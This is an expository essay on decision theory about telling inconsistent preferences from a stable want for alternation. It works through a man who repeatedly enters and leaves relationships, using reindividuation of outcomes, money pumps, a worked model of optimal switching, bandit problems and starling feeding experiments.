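# How to tell inconsistent preferences from a stable want for alternation

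## The question and the possible explanations

In decision theory, the formal study of choice, a person has inconsistent preferences if no single ranking of outcomes can fit what they prefer, even when the outcomes are described in all the detail the person cares about. Switching, or moving repeatedly between the same two options or states, often looks like a symptom of this, as when someone leaves a job to freelance, goes back to a job, and resigns again a year later. But switching can also come from a stable want for alternation, which is an unchanging preference for a history that alternates between two states over a history spent entirely in either one. Everybody switches between sleeping and waking every day, for example, and nobody thinks they should settle on one. The switching itself looks the same in both cases, so an observer needs some other way to tell them apart.

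### Three cases

A couple like to have sex every evening. They undress, make love, then dress again and get out of bed. At nine o'clock they prefer undressing to staying dressed, and at ten they prefer dressing to staying undressed. Described as a series of trades, these choices form a loop that takes time and leaves the couple where they began.

A man wants a relationship whenever he is single and wants to be single whenever he is in one. He has acted on both wants several times.

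A traveller who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose spends a lot on taxis going in circles. *Consistencies as meta preferences*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, compares this traveller with one who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. The second traveller pays for the same rides, but they make perfect sense. The essay credits the first example to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who used it to illustrate pure waste. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) has a driver circling between Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley, and *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) uses Memphis, New York and Chicago. The essay argues that the route alone does not show that the rides are wasteful.

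The couple and the man both come from the comments under *Against utility functions*, a LessWrong forum post by a user whom others in the thread call Qiaochu. Qiaochu urged people to stop using the utility function, a concept from decision theory, when they talk about human ethics. A commenter agreed and brought up the couple, a puzzle they had posed before. They had been told that in the objectionable kind of circular preference, all the preferences are held at the same time, whereas the couple want different things at different times. The commenter had then asked which real situations do count as the objectionable kind, and got no satisfactory reply. The closest example they could think of was the man who keeps entering and leaving relationships.

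Another commenter thought the man did look inconsistent, which prompted the question in its present form: how can one distinguish a man who is worse off for repeatedly entering and leaving relationships from one who truly wants to be in relationships periodically, as people want both sleep and waking? Two quick answers in the thread were to talk to him and to imagine a pill that stops him from switching. The same difficulty arises in more technical work. In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav tries to repair the preferences of an agent that reliably acts in cycles, and notes in passing that someone must first detect which of those cycles come from inconsistent preferences.

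### The basic concepts

To prefer A to B is to rank A above B, and a person can do this without ever having to choose between them. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the standard theory, Gustafsson (2022) treats a preference as a disposition to rank one option above the other when comparing them.

Since nobody can observe a disposition directly, economists often work from revealed preferences, the preferences that a person's choices show. The man's departures show that he preferred leaving at the moment he left. An endorsed preference is one the person stands by after reflecting on it with the relevant facts in view. Revealed and endorsed preferences can differ. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or act on. In the clear-cut example from Steiner's *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, a smoker chooses cigarettes but has a meta-preference against smoking.

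Transitivity requires that someone who likes A at least as well as B, and B at least as well as C, also likes A at least as well as C. A person with a circular preference breaks this rule by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A at the same time. This can happen to sensible people. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who takes less sugar whenever the taste is the same. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three and, having a sweet tooth, prefers three to one.

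The usual objection to circular preferences is that they turn a person into a money pump, someone who accepts a series of trades that each look good and ends up where they started but poorer. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the argument to a paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes.

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. The value of a gamble is the sum of the numbers for its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose winning $100 gets the number 1 and winning $10 gets 0. Then a 90% chance of $100, with $10 otherwise, is worth 0.9, an 80% chance is worth 0.8, and the person prefers the first gamble. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences among gambles obey a short list of axioms, including transitivity,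 then some utility function reproduces those preferences exactly. The coffee drinker has no such function, because one lump would need a higher number than two, two a higher number than three, and three a higher number than one, which would make the number for one lump higher than itself.

A want for alternation raises no such difficulty, because outcomes can be whole histories. A commenter under *Against utility functions* made this point about the theorem in general. For example, suppose the man spends each of two years either single or in a relationship. The two histories in which the second year differs from the first get the number 1, and the other two get 0. If he was single in the first year, he will choose a relationship for the second, and if he was in a relationship, he will choose to be single. The same fixed numbers account for both choices.

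### Why two options cannot form a circle

The traveller can rank the cities in a circle because there are three of them. As far as anyone has described him, the man has only two options, and transitivity cannot fail with only two.

A ≽ B means that the person likes A at least as well as B. Transitivity requires that whenever X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, also X ≽ Z. Preferences between only two options cannot break this rule, because at least two of X, Y and Z must be the same option. If X and Y are the same, the conclusion X ≽ Z repeats the premise Y ≽ Z. If Y and Z are the same, it repeats the premise X ≽ Y. If X and Z are the same, the conclusion is that the person likes an option at least as well as itself, which is always true.

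Nor can the man strictly prefer each option to the other. Strict preference for A over B means that A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. Strict preference for B over A means the reverse. To have both, he would have to like A at least as well as B and also not like A at least as well as B. Gustafsson accordingly sets two-step circles aside as impossible by definition, and starts his argument with three. (The man may turn out to have three options in view, such as being single, staying with this partner and finding another one. In that case a circle is possible again, but somebody has to show that he ranks them in one.)

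So anyone who calls the man's preferences incoherent must mean something else, and there seem to be two possibilities. One is that he prefers each state to the other at the same time. He can't strictly prefer each to the other, so the claim must be about his answers. Within the same hour, with nothing he cares about having changed, he would choose being single if someone described it as freedom and reject it if someone described it as loneliness, and no ranking of the two states fits both answers.

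The other possible explanation is that he acts over time in a way that defeats his own aims. His preferences may be orderly on any given day, yet over many days he may end up with less of everything he wants. Omohundro calls a system exploited if it loses resources "with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". By that standard the couple and the commuter are not exploited, because the couple get something they value for the time they lose each evening, and the commuter gets a job and a weekend. Nobody has yet found out whether the man gets anything comparable. The standard money-pump argument does not settle this, because Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences constant from the first trade to the last, while the man's preference between his two states appears to change from one move to the next.

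### What could produce the switching

There are at least eight explanations of the man's behaviour, and several of them could be true of him together.

He may have a stable want for alternation, and want relationships to come and go. *Consistencies as meta preferences* gives a modest everyday example of a person who wants their average amount of social interaction over the past week to stay within a certain range. The same want leads this person to look for company after a quiet week and avoid it after a crowded one.

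A want for alternation is closely related to state-dependent value, which depends on a person's present condition or recent history, as the value of food depends on hunger. One commenter in the LessWrong thread imagined a robot car whose goal is to drive as many miles as possible. Every day it burns its fuel and fills up, and with a full tank it has no use for more. But alternating between full and empty is not part of its goal, and a bottomless tank would suit it better. By contrast, a person who wants the alternation itself would miss it if it stopped. In practice the two overlap, most obviously in boredom. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference*, for example, describes someone who prefers oranges if, and only if, they have eaten apples all week.

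Another possibility is that the man hardly cares which state he is in. If the two are worth nearly the same to him, a bad week or a good party may be enough to change his choice. Economists describe such people with random utility, a model in which the person always picks what they prefer at that moment, but what they prefer varies by chance. A preferential gap, as Gustafsson calls it, looks similar from outside, but here the person can neither rank one option above the other nor call them equal, perhaps because the options are good in such different ways. One way to distinguish the two cases is to add a little money to one option. Someone who was indifferent will then prefer that option, while someone with a gap may still be unable to rank the two.

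People also randomize deliberately, giving different answers to the same question to get a mix of the options. A man who cannot tell which life is better for him may prefer some of each to risking everything on one. Unlike the man who wants alternation, he need not care about the order, and three relationships in a row would not disappoint him.

The person may also have learned something or simply changed. He may discover that living with someone means living with their dog, or at forty he may no longer like what he liked at thirty. This explains one reversal well, and perhaps two. It is a strained explanation for a fifth, because a taste that changes back whenever his circumstances do is hard to distinguish from a taste that depends on those circumstances.

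He may also forecast badly. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* describes a person who wants apples today, will want oranges tomorrow, and falsely believes today that they will want apples tomorrow. The man makes the same mistake if he pictures a relationship without its quarrels while he is single, and single life without its loneliness while he is in a relationship. His preferences between the two states as they really are might be quite steady. Omohundro tells of a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, then came back to do so every day for a month. He offers the bird as an example of a flaw in a preference system, but by his own account the bird's mistake was a false belief, and it is reasonable for a bird to want to drive off rivals.

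Each state may also meet only part of what he wants, closeness in one and freedom in the other, so that he always feels the lack of whichever is missing. The remaining explanation is that his preferences are incoherent. In that case, his wants fit no ranking of states or of histories, and better information would not give him one.

### Which of these are irrational

Decision theorists like Gustafsson judge rationality by how preferences fit together, and most of the explanations meet that standard. A person can rationally want alternation, value options differently depending on their state, or change their tastes. Someone who is exactly indifferent may pick at random. A preferential gap does not meet the standard, because Gustafsson argues that a rational person can always rank two options or call them equal. Deliberate randomization is also hard to defend if the man strictly prefers the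 mixture to both options, because the mixture's expected utility is a weighted average of theirs and cannot exceed the higher one. He could reply that he values variety as such, but then he is describing a different outcome, and his explanation is closer to a want for alternation.

One commenter on *Against utility functions* tentatively concluded that the axioms behind these verdicts are at fault, citing the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes. In these two sets of choices between gambles, many intelligent people violate the axioms and continue to do so even after someone explains the violation. If the commenter is right, a man stuck between two incomparable lives has made no error.

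Forecasting badly is a different kind of fault. One wrong forecast does not make a person irrational. But the rational agent in Omohundro's talk updates its picture of the world after each action, and a man who is surprised by an empty Sunday for the fifth time has not done that. The commenter who proposed the conflict between closeness and freedom would not call him simply irrational. In the commenter's view, the man is trying to satisfy both wants, does not know how, and would do better if somebody showed him.

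The commenter who started the discussion had a more basic objection to the verdicts, which was that a pattern of preferences can be called a failure only if there is a goal it fails to serve. In the textbook cases the goal is money, so a betting office should obey the axioms. There is no such agreed measure for a life, and to this commenter the man's problem seemed to be that he spent so much of his time unhappy. Someone in the thread partly defended even plain incoherence, arguing that inconsistency can protect people from very bad decisions, since a man who picks a side just to be consistent may pick the wrong one and stick to it.

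*Consistencies as meta preferences* goes furthest in this direction, arguing that there is no sharp line between consistent and inconsistent behaviour, and that people call a want inconsistent only after using their meta-preferences to decide which of their wants are the true ones. A fluctuating want can be an error, a true preference, or a means to something steadier, such as feeling connected to other people. The essay warns against applying any one of these readings to every case. Treating every fluctuation as an error would leave people with no preferences, treating every one as a true preference would give authority to each passing mood, and treating every one as a means would imply that a drug that produced the feeling of connection would do as well as friends. For the man, this implies that a record of his moves and a list of what he wanted at each of them are not enough to settle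 the matter, because what he thinks of those wants is also evidence.

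## Describe the options in the detail the person cares about

Whether the man's preferences are inconsistent depends on what he is choosing between. A relationship after a year alone may be a very different thing to him from a relationship after a year with the same person, just as lunch is different for someone who has already eaten. If so, the relationship he wanted last spring and the one he rejects now are different options, and his attitudes to them do not conflict, even though "a relationship" describes both.

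### Maurice and the polite guest

Philosophers often discuss this step using Maurice, a character in John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to going mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, so his preferences are circular. Filipović (2024) gives Maurice's reasons in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing. He sees choosing Rome over the mountains as cultured rather than cowardly.

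For Maurice, then, "home" covers two outcomes. H₁ is staying at home when the alternative was Rome, and H₂ is staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering. His preferences now form a single ranking, H₁ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H₂. All three of his original choices follow from it, and no outcome ranks above itself. Decision theorists call this reindividuation, or redescription.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives a similar case from the economist Amartya Sen. A host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and keeps whichever one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but when offered both apples, politely takes the small one. These choices are circular if the options are listed only as fruit, but not if the list distinguishes taking the big apple from taking the big apple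 and leaving the host with the small one.

Another of Sen's examples is closer to the man's case, because it has only two options. A person at dinner takes nothing when the basket holds one apple, but takes an apple when it holds two. The person doesn't want to take the last apple, but an observer who records only "apple" or "no apple" sees a preference reverse. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

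In a later paper, *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen points out that people may also care about how a choice comes about, including who makes it. The man may feel differently about being single if he left than if she did. Sen adds that people often have to choose before they have made up their minds. The man has to be either single or with her while he thinks it over, so some of his time in each state may not reflect a settled preference.

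### The threat of emptiness

Redescribing the options works for Maurice, but it works equally well for people who don't seem entitled to it. Filipović imagines an investor called Herb who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of Fiat next to Volkswagen but likes it next to Renault. Splitting "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" removes the cycle from Herb's preferences, just as redescription did for Maurice's.

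Anyone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can make these preferences transitive by dividing A into "A rather than B" and "A rather than C", then ranking the first above B and the second below C. If every such division is allowed, transitivity rules out no preferences at all, a worry Broome raises in a passage that Mamou quotes.

Adding detail to the man's options soon makes it impossible to show that his preferences are inconsistent. Suppose SR stands for a year in a relationship after a year alone, SS for a second year alone, RS for a year alone after a year in a relationship, and RR for a second year in a relationship. His moves show that he prefers SR to SS, and RS to RR. These preferences can't contradict each other because no outcome occurs in both comparisons. If the descriptions cover ten years, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible histories, and he will live through only one of them.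 At that level of detail he never faces the same choice twice, so nothing he does could reveal an inconsistency.

Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, explains what goes wrong when every option is labelled with the option it competes with. A person might prefer "a compared with b" to "b compared with a", and "b compared with c" to "c compared with b". Nothing follows about a and c, because "b compared with a" and "b compared with c" are now different items. The labels remove intransitivity, but they also remove transitivity, because the person's preferences no longer bear on one another.

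### Who decides which differences count

Broome wants to limit redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. If staying at home really would be cowardly when the mountains were on offer, that makes the outcome worse, and Maurice may treat "home" as two outcomes, H₁ and H₂. Otherwise they are the same outcome and his preferences are circular. Broome also offers a version in which, without such a difference, Maurice may list H₁ and H₂ separately but must be indifferent between them. His preferences fail this version too, since H₁ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H₂ ranks H₁ above H₂.

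Broome argues against a position named after David Hume. Humeans think no preference is irrational by itself, even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, including circular ones. He argues that moderates cannot hold both views. To stop people like Herb from splitting outcomes at will, they would have to say that some single preference, such as the one between the two Fiats, is irrational by itself, which Humeans deny.

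Justifiers are hard to identify in practice. In Filipović's variation on Maurice's story, Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly watching it after refusing to go to them. If feeling silly justifies the split, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of Fiat next to Volkswagen doesn't. If feeling silly is not enough, Maurice may fairly ask why he should ignore something that matters to him. The same problem arises in the man's case. Most people would accept loneliness as a reason to treat a tenth month alone as worse than a first, but they might disagree about boredom with a kind partner. An observer who has to decide whether that boredom counts before testing for consistency will partly be reporting their own view of how to live.

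Humeans reply that only what the agent cares about should matter. James Dreier, whose argument both Mamou and Filipović discuss, tries to make this standard strict enough by asking about choices that nobody could face. Since H₁ ≻ R and R ≻ M, Maurice must also prefer H₁ to M to be consistent. He can never choose between them, because H₁ means staying at home when the alternative is Rome. But he can imagine a quiet week at home with no question of cowardice, and say whether he would like it better than a week of mountaineering. If he says no, his preferences are intransitive even after redescription.

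Mamou objects that Dreier's question may be about dividing the wrong outcome. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for other reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves the city, so she prefers Rome to the mountains. But she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home, so Rome is the outcome that needs dividing in her case. She seems as reasonable as Maurice, though nothing in her story suggests that she would rank H₁ above M.

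This matters for the man, because at least three descriptions fit his moves:

- A new relationship is better than being single, and being single is better than an old relationship. Only "relationship" needs dividing.
- Being newly single is better than a relationship, and a relationship is better than being single for a long time. Only "single" needs dividing.
- Both states change with time, and he likes each of them best after a spell of the other.

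Somebody with the first ranking would happily go straight from one new partner to the next, or stay for good in a relationship that remained new. Somebody with the second might be content with a partner who often worked abroad. Only the third comes close to a stable want for alternation, and even someone with that ranking may value the freshness of each state rather than the alternation itself. Dreier's kind of question helps to separate the rankings, for example by asking the man whether he would want to leave a relationship that still felt new after five years.

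Mamou thinks that when decision theorists test someone's preferences, they take a description of the options as given and assume it contains everything the person cares about. Maurice may use the three holidays or the four outcomes, but he cannot maintain that both lists are complete. Deciding which list is right requires another theory, which Mamou thinks philosophers still have to develop.

Mamou illustrates the point with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose the certain programme. When the same programmes are described by how many will die, 400 for certain or a two-thirds chance of all 600, most people choose the gamble. Economists usually call this inconsistent, but Mamou notes that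 it is only inconsistent if people care about nothing except how many live and die. Calling the man inconsistent because he welcomes "freedom" and refuses "loneliness" within the hour relies on a similar assumption, that he means the same life by both words. He probably does, but somebody should check.

Filipović objects that Herb cares very much which shares appear side by side, so a description of everything he cares about will include it. He can answer Dreier's hypothetical questions to match, and he passes every test that depends on his own interests. Any test that overrules those interests needs a further theory of which interests are rational, and decision theorists have not agreed on one. But a Humean can answer Herb with a second constraint, which Broome says moderate Humeans accept. People should prefer the means to the results they prefer, unless they care about the means for their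 own sake. Herb wants only returns, and Volkswagen's presence on the list does not affect Fiat's returns, so it is irrelevant to his own aim. If he insists that he also hates the pairing for its own sake, then returns are not all he wants, and a Humean will have to accept his ranking as odd but consistent.

### Leaving the circle alone

Baumann and Filipović would both rather keep the plain descriptions and accept that some circles are rational. Baumann's example is a man called Fred, who is hungry and can buy a slice of pizza for $2, a plate of spaghetti for $4 or a saltimbocca for $6. An extra $2 hardly matters to Fred, so he would pay it each time for better food. An extra $4 does matter, so he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca. Baumann gives each comparison a number for taste and a number for money, and adds them up:

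| Preference | Advantage in taste | Advantage in money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | 0.799 | 0.199 |

Every total is positive, so Fred's preferences among the meals form a circle. The taste numbers add up, since two steps of 0.3 make 0.6, but the money numbers don't, because a $4 difference weighs about 800 times as much as a $2 difference. Baumann argues that preferences like Fred's can be rational when at least two independent considerations are in play and at least one of them grows unevenly, as money does here. Baumann does call someone irrational if they rank three fruits in a circle on taste alone.

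One objection is that Fred has miscounted, since the $4 he minds is the sum of two $2 amounts that he treated as nearly free. Baumann replies that options have value only in comparison with other options, so there is no correct total for Fred to have missed. Readers who believe that a meal can simply be worth a certain amount to someone will not accept this strong claim.

The pattern fits a familiar kind of love affair rather well. Suppose the man can live alone, see someone at weekends, or live with her. He prefers seeing her at weekends to living alone because it brings him closeness and takes away little of his freedom, and he prefers living with her to seeing her at weekends for the same reason. But when he compares living together with living alone, the loss of freedom looks enormous and he leaves. His preferences would then form a real circle, which could not appear if the only options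 described were being alone and being with someone. That is a good reason to ask about the stages of his relationships before settling on a description. He would also differ from someone who wants alternation, because he would take no pleasure in the
changes themselves and would keep moving only because another arrangement always looked better.

Filipović suggests that people with circular preferences can still choose sensibly if they take the first option that is good enough. Maurice would accept the first tolerable holiday and stop looking. Evidently, either the man does not choose this way or at least one of his two lives is not good enough.

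Filipović also argues that redescription fails to protect Maurice from a money pump. A trader can charge him a little to swap mountaineering for Rome, and a little more to swap Rome for home. The trader then offers mountaineering again. Staying home would now be cowardly, so Maurice pays to go mountaineering. Broome thinks this is like stealing someone's shirt and selling it back to him, which doesn't show that the victim is irrational. Filipović answers that the trader knows nothing Maurice doesn't, and that consistency has little practical use if it can't prevent such losses. The man doesn't need a trader to change his options, because a new relationship becomes an old one with time.

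Although Filipović criticizes redescription, his plain descriptions of options can in principle include the man's past. He would identify outcomes by what a person can choose and end up with, whatever else was on offer, and he accepts that $100 somebody stole is a different outcome from $100 somebody received as a gift. A relationship after a year alone also passes this test, because the man can have one regardless of which other lives he might have chosen that day. Maurice's cowardly week at home does not, since it exists only because he refused the mountains.

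### Errors, preferences and means

The Alignment Forum essay offers three readings of a fluctuating want, as an error, a true preference or a means, and each corresponds to a different way of describing the man's options. An observer who calls the fluctuation an error describes the options as two states, without any history, and demands that he settle on one. An observer who calls it a true preference includes the history, such as how much company he has had lately. If the fluctuation is a means, the observer can drop both states and describe outcomes by what they give him, such as closeness.

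The essay's warning against overusing any one reading therefore applies to descriptions too. If we read too many apparent preferences as errors or means, the list of outcomes gets so short that someone could give up all their friends in return for enough delicious food. If we read too many as true preferences, every mood gets its own entry in the ranking, which brings back the emptiness problem.

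Sen's argument supports part of the essay's conclusion that we have to settle what the true preferences are before we can judge consistency, since the choices alone don't show which differences matter. Even in experiments with money, experimenters have to assume that the differences between one pound and another don't matter, which may not be true for a coin collector.

But the conclusion requires more than an observer needs. To test for consistency, an observer has to know which differences a person cares about, which is much less than knowing which of their wants are the true ones. The essay's author gives a good example, though he doesn't use it to make this point. His favourite film depends on his mood, and he would like to keep most of his changes of mood but get rid of some very bad ones. An observer could record which films he prefers in which moods, and check whether he ranks them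 the same way whenever a mood returns, without deciding which moods he ought to keep. His wish to be rid of some moods is a meta-preference. It concerns whether he stands by what he wants, which is a separate question from whether his preferences are consistent.

### How much history to include

A workable rule is to include a piece of history in an option's description only if the person cares about it, or about something it changes in the life on offer, and then to use the same description for every choice. The first part keeps the observer from treating every appetite as a contradiction. The second makes transitivity a meaningful test, because a feature that explains one apparent inconsistency must also be counted in the person's other choices, where it may reveal another.

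For the man, it is best to start with the two bare states and add one feature at a time. Suppose he says that what matters is how long he has been in his present state, because relationships go stale for him and being alone does not. The description now has three outcomes, and he might value a new relationship at 10, being single at 6 and an old relationship at 2. Asked simply whether he prefers relationships to being single, he may have no idea. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which Mamou applies to Maurice, shows why. In Jeffrey's theory the value of a loosely described option is an average of the more exact outcomes it might turn out to be, weighted by their probabilities:

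value of a relationship = (10 × probability that it is new) + (2 × probability that it is old)

He always rates a new relationship at 10, being single at 6, and a relationship that has lasted two years at 2. If he thinks of new and old relationships as equally likely, the average is 6, the same as being single. But any relationship he could enter while single would be new, so he looks for one. After two years with someone, he rates staying below being single, so he leaves.

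He has said that how long he has been single makes no difference to how much he likes it, so he should be as ready for a new relationship in his first month alone as in his twelfth. If he turns down someone he likes in the first month because he has only just got his flat back, the length of time does matter to him. The observer can add it to the description, provided that it also makes sense of his earlier break-ups. It is better to ask him for such features before his next move, because afterwards he will be tempted to find a difference that excuses whatever he did.

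The description should leave out details the person doesn't care about, even if they fit his past choices. If all of a man's relationships began in spring, but he would be just as happy to meet the same woman in October, the season does not belong in the description. If he accepts one partner after a lonely winter, refuses another just like her after the next, and can think of no difference between the two occasions that matters to him, the observer should stop adding features, because his choice has changed while the options, as he sees them, have not. He may be incoherent, nearly indifferent, or choosing at random, but his history no longer explains the reversal.

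## Work out whether switching pays

A description of the options can explain every move the man has made without showing whether the moves benefit him. To find out, an observer has to add up what the man gets from each state, subtract what he loses by switching, and compare the result with what he would get by staying put. Nobody has these figures for a real life, so it helps to start with invented people whose gains we can stipulate.

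### When alternation is the best plan

Ruth has a flat in the city and a cottage by the sea, and she is always in one or the other. When she arrives at either, it gives her value at a rate of 10 a day. The rate falls by 2 a day as the novelty wears off, reaches 0 after five days and stays at 0 until she leaves. By the time she returns, the rate is back to 10. Each move reduces her total value by c, which covers the fare and the trouble of packing.

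Over a stay of T days, up to five, the rate falls evenly from 10 to 10 − 2T. It therefore averages 10 − T, and the whole stay is worth T × (10 − T). She pays for one move per stay, so we subtract c and divide by T to get what she nets:

average per day = 10 − T − c/T

Long stays hurt her because the place goes stale, and short ones because she pays for moving more often. The best length is easier to see if we write the same formula another way:

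average per day = 10 − 2√c − (√T − √(c/T))²

The squared term can't be negative, and it is zero only when T = √c. Her best stay is therefore √c days, which gives her an average of 10 − 2√c. If a move costs 4, she should move every two days, and she averages 6:

| Days per stay | Value of the stay | After paying 4 to move | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 | 17 | 5.67 |
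| 4 | 24 | 20 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 | 21 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 25 | 21 | 2.1 |

If she settled in one place for good, she would get 25 over the first five days and nothing after that, so her long-run average would be 0. Alternating does much better than staying in either place, and one fixed ranking of histories explains all her moves.

The best stay in days is the square root of the cost of moving, so quadrupling the cost doubles the stay. At a cost of 16, she should stay four days at a time, and she averages only 2. At 25, the best stay is five days and the average is 0, which is no better than settling. At any higher cost, she should stop moving.

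Ruth should also leave each place while it still gives her something. After √c days the rate has fallen to 10 − 2√c, which equals her average, and staying longer would lower that average. When c is 4, she should leave the cottage while it is still worth 6 a day to her. If she waited until she could get nothing more from it, she would average 4.2 a day instead of 6. Similarly, a man who stays in every relationship until it is worthless to him may be right to alternate but stay too long each time.

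These figures compare switching with staying, but they don't show that anyone is happy. If every rate were 8 lower, each place would start at 2 and sink to −8. Ruth's best plan would still be to move every two days, but she would average −2, against −8 if she settled. The man could likewise be unhappy much of the time and still be right to keep switching. If each place levelled off at 6 instead of 0, Ruth would do as well by settling as by moving, and she wouldn't have to keep packing.

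### Patches that recover

Biologists know Ruth's rule for leaving as the marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov proposed in 1976. It applies to an animal that feeds in separate patches, such as a bird feeding in one bush after another. A bush yields less the longer the bird stays, and the flight to the next one yields nothing. The bird does best if it leaves when its rate of intake in the bush has dropped to its average rate for the whole habitat, including flights. The further apart the bushes are, the longer it should stay in each.

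Ruth loses a fixed amount with each move, while the bird loses flying time, but that difference matters less than the fact that she keeps returning to the same two places. Her plan works only if each place recovers while she is away. If a place regains 2 for every day of her absence, two days away make up for two days of use. If it regains only 1, it never gets back to 10 on her two-day schedule, and before long she arrives to a rate of 2, which falls to zero after a day. She then gains 1 from each stay and loses 4 with each move, for a net loss of 1.5 a day. With equal stays, the best she could do is move every ten days and average 2.1 a day, getting nothing for the second half of each stay. An observer should therefore ask the man whether single life still feels fresh when he returns to it, or a little less so each time.

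Computer scientists have studied the same trade-off in bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options to collect as much reward as possible. In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020), an option gives a base reward minus a penalty for satiation, which builds with use and fades with rest. *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards* (2021) covers options whose rewards grow the longer the player leaves them alone. Ruth's case is closest to *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (2021), where the reward depends on how long ago the player last switched to or away from an option.

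*Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (2007) separates the cost of switching into closing down the old option and setting up the new one. The man incurs both, the first in the break-up and the second in the search. If the two states wear out at the same speed, only the total switching cost over a full round matters, and c is half that total. A painful break-up followed by an easy return to single life can therefore have the same average cost as two moderately unpleasant moves.

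### Starlings with different appetites

A diner prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her preferences look circular only because her appetite changes. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) give this example in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*. They suspected that some biologists had mistaken similar changes in animals' choices for inconsistent preferences.

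Several experiments seemed to show that animals change their preference between two foods when the experimenter adds an inferior third option, or decoy. A consistent chooser should ignore a decoy. But animals have to learn about options by trying them, so the amount of food a decoy supplies during training also affects how hungry they are. Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested this with European starlings, which chose between a large meal after a long delay and a small meal after a short one. They used two decoys, one of which supplied more food over a session than the other.

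The experimenters first removed the decoys and used extra feeding to imitate the difference in intake. The leaner diet alone strengthened the birds' preference for the large meal (p < 0.008). Six other birds then trained with the decoys and ate only what these supplied. Their preferences shifted in the same direction (p = 0.06), and some comparisons between the two diets broke the standard rules of consistency. For six more birds, the experimenters topped up the food so that both decoys gave the same intake. They found no difference between the decoys (p = 0.677) and no violations of the rules.

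With six birds in a group, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. The stronger evidence is that extra food reproduced the shift without a decoy, while adding or removing a decoy made no detectable difference when intake stayed the same.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues think hunger may also explain an earlier result with grey jays. Jays that had faced one set of choices took more risk for three raisins than jays that had faced another, and the original researchers attributed this to a cognitive bias. But nobody had equalised the birds' hoards. The jays that took less risk had already collected about 62 raisins each and the others about 25, so the others may have taken more risk because they had more to gain.

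They don't claim that an animal's state explains every inconsistency, and a later experiment supports their caution. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) let starlings choose between options that gave food with different probabilities. The birds preferred the option that gave food less often if it signalled straight away whether food was coming, so they got less food, even though they couldn't use the information. The researchers argue that this preference would help in the wild, where a predator that knows its prey will escape can abandon the chase. A habit with a sensible origin can therefore still leave an animal worse off in its current situation.

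### The same moves from a wrong forecast

Colin also has a flat and a cottage. He moves on the same days as Ruth and loses the same 4 each time. Either place gives him a steady 3 a day, but wherever he is, he expects the other to give him 10, and he loses patience after two days. He averages 3 − 4/2 = 1 a day, when he could have 3 by staying in either place. He would gain 2 a day by settling, whereas Ruth would lose 6.

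Someone who saw only Ruth's and Colin's train tickets would think them alike, but a higher fare might reveal the difference. If a move cost 16, Ruth would stay four days at a time. Colin expects to gain 7 a day by moving, so he would expect to recover the fare in less than two and a half days. If he kept moving every two days, he would average −5.

Like the bird at the car bumper, Colin has a false belief rather than inconsistent preferences. His forecast survives so many visits presumably because he always has an excuse for the last one, such as the rain.

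### Wanting whatever one lacks

Some people might behave like Colin without making any mistake about the facts. They might want something because they don't have it, and stop wanting it once they do. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a new edition of a chapter from the 1980s, the philosopher Jon Elster calls such preferences counteradaptive. He calls the converse adaptive, because people adjust what they want to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

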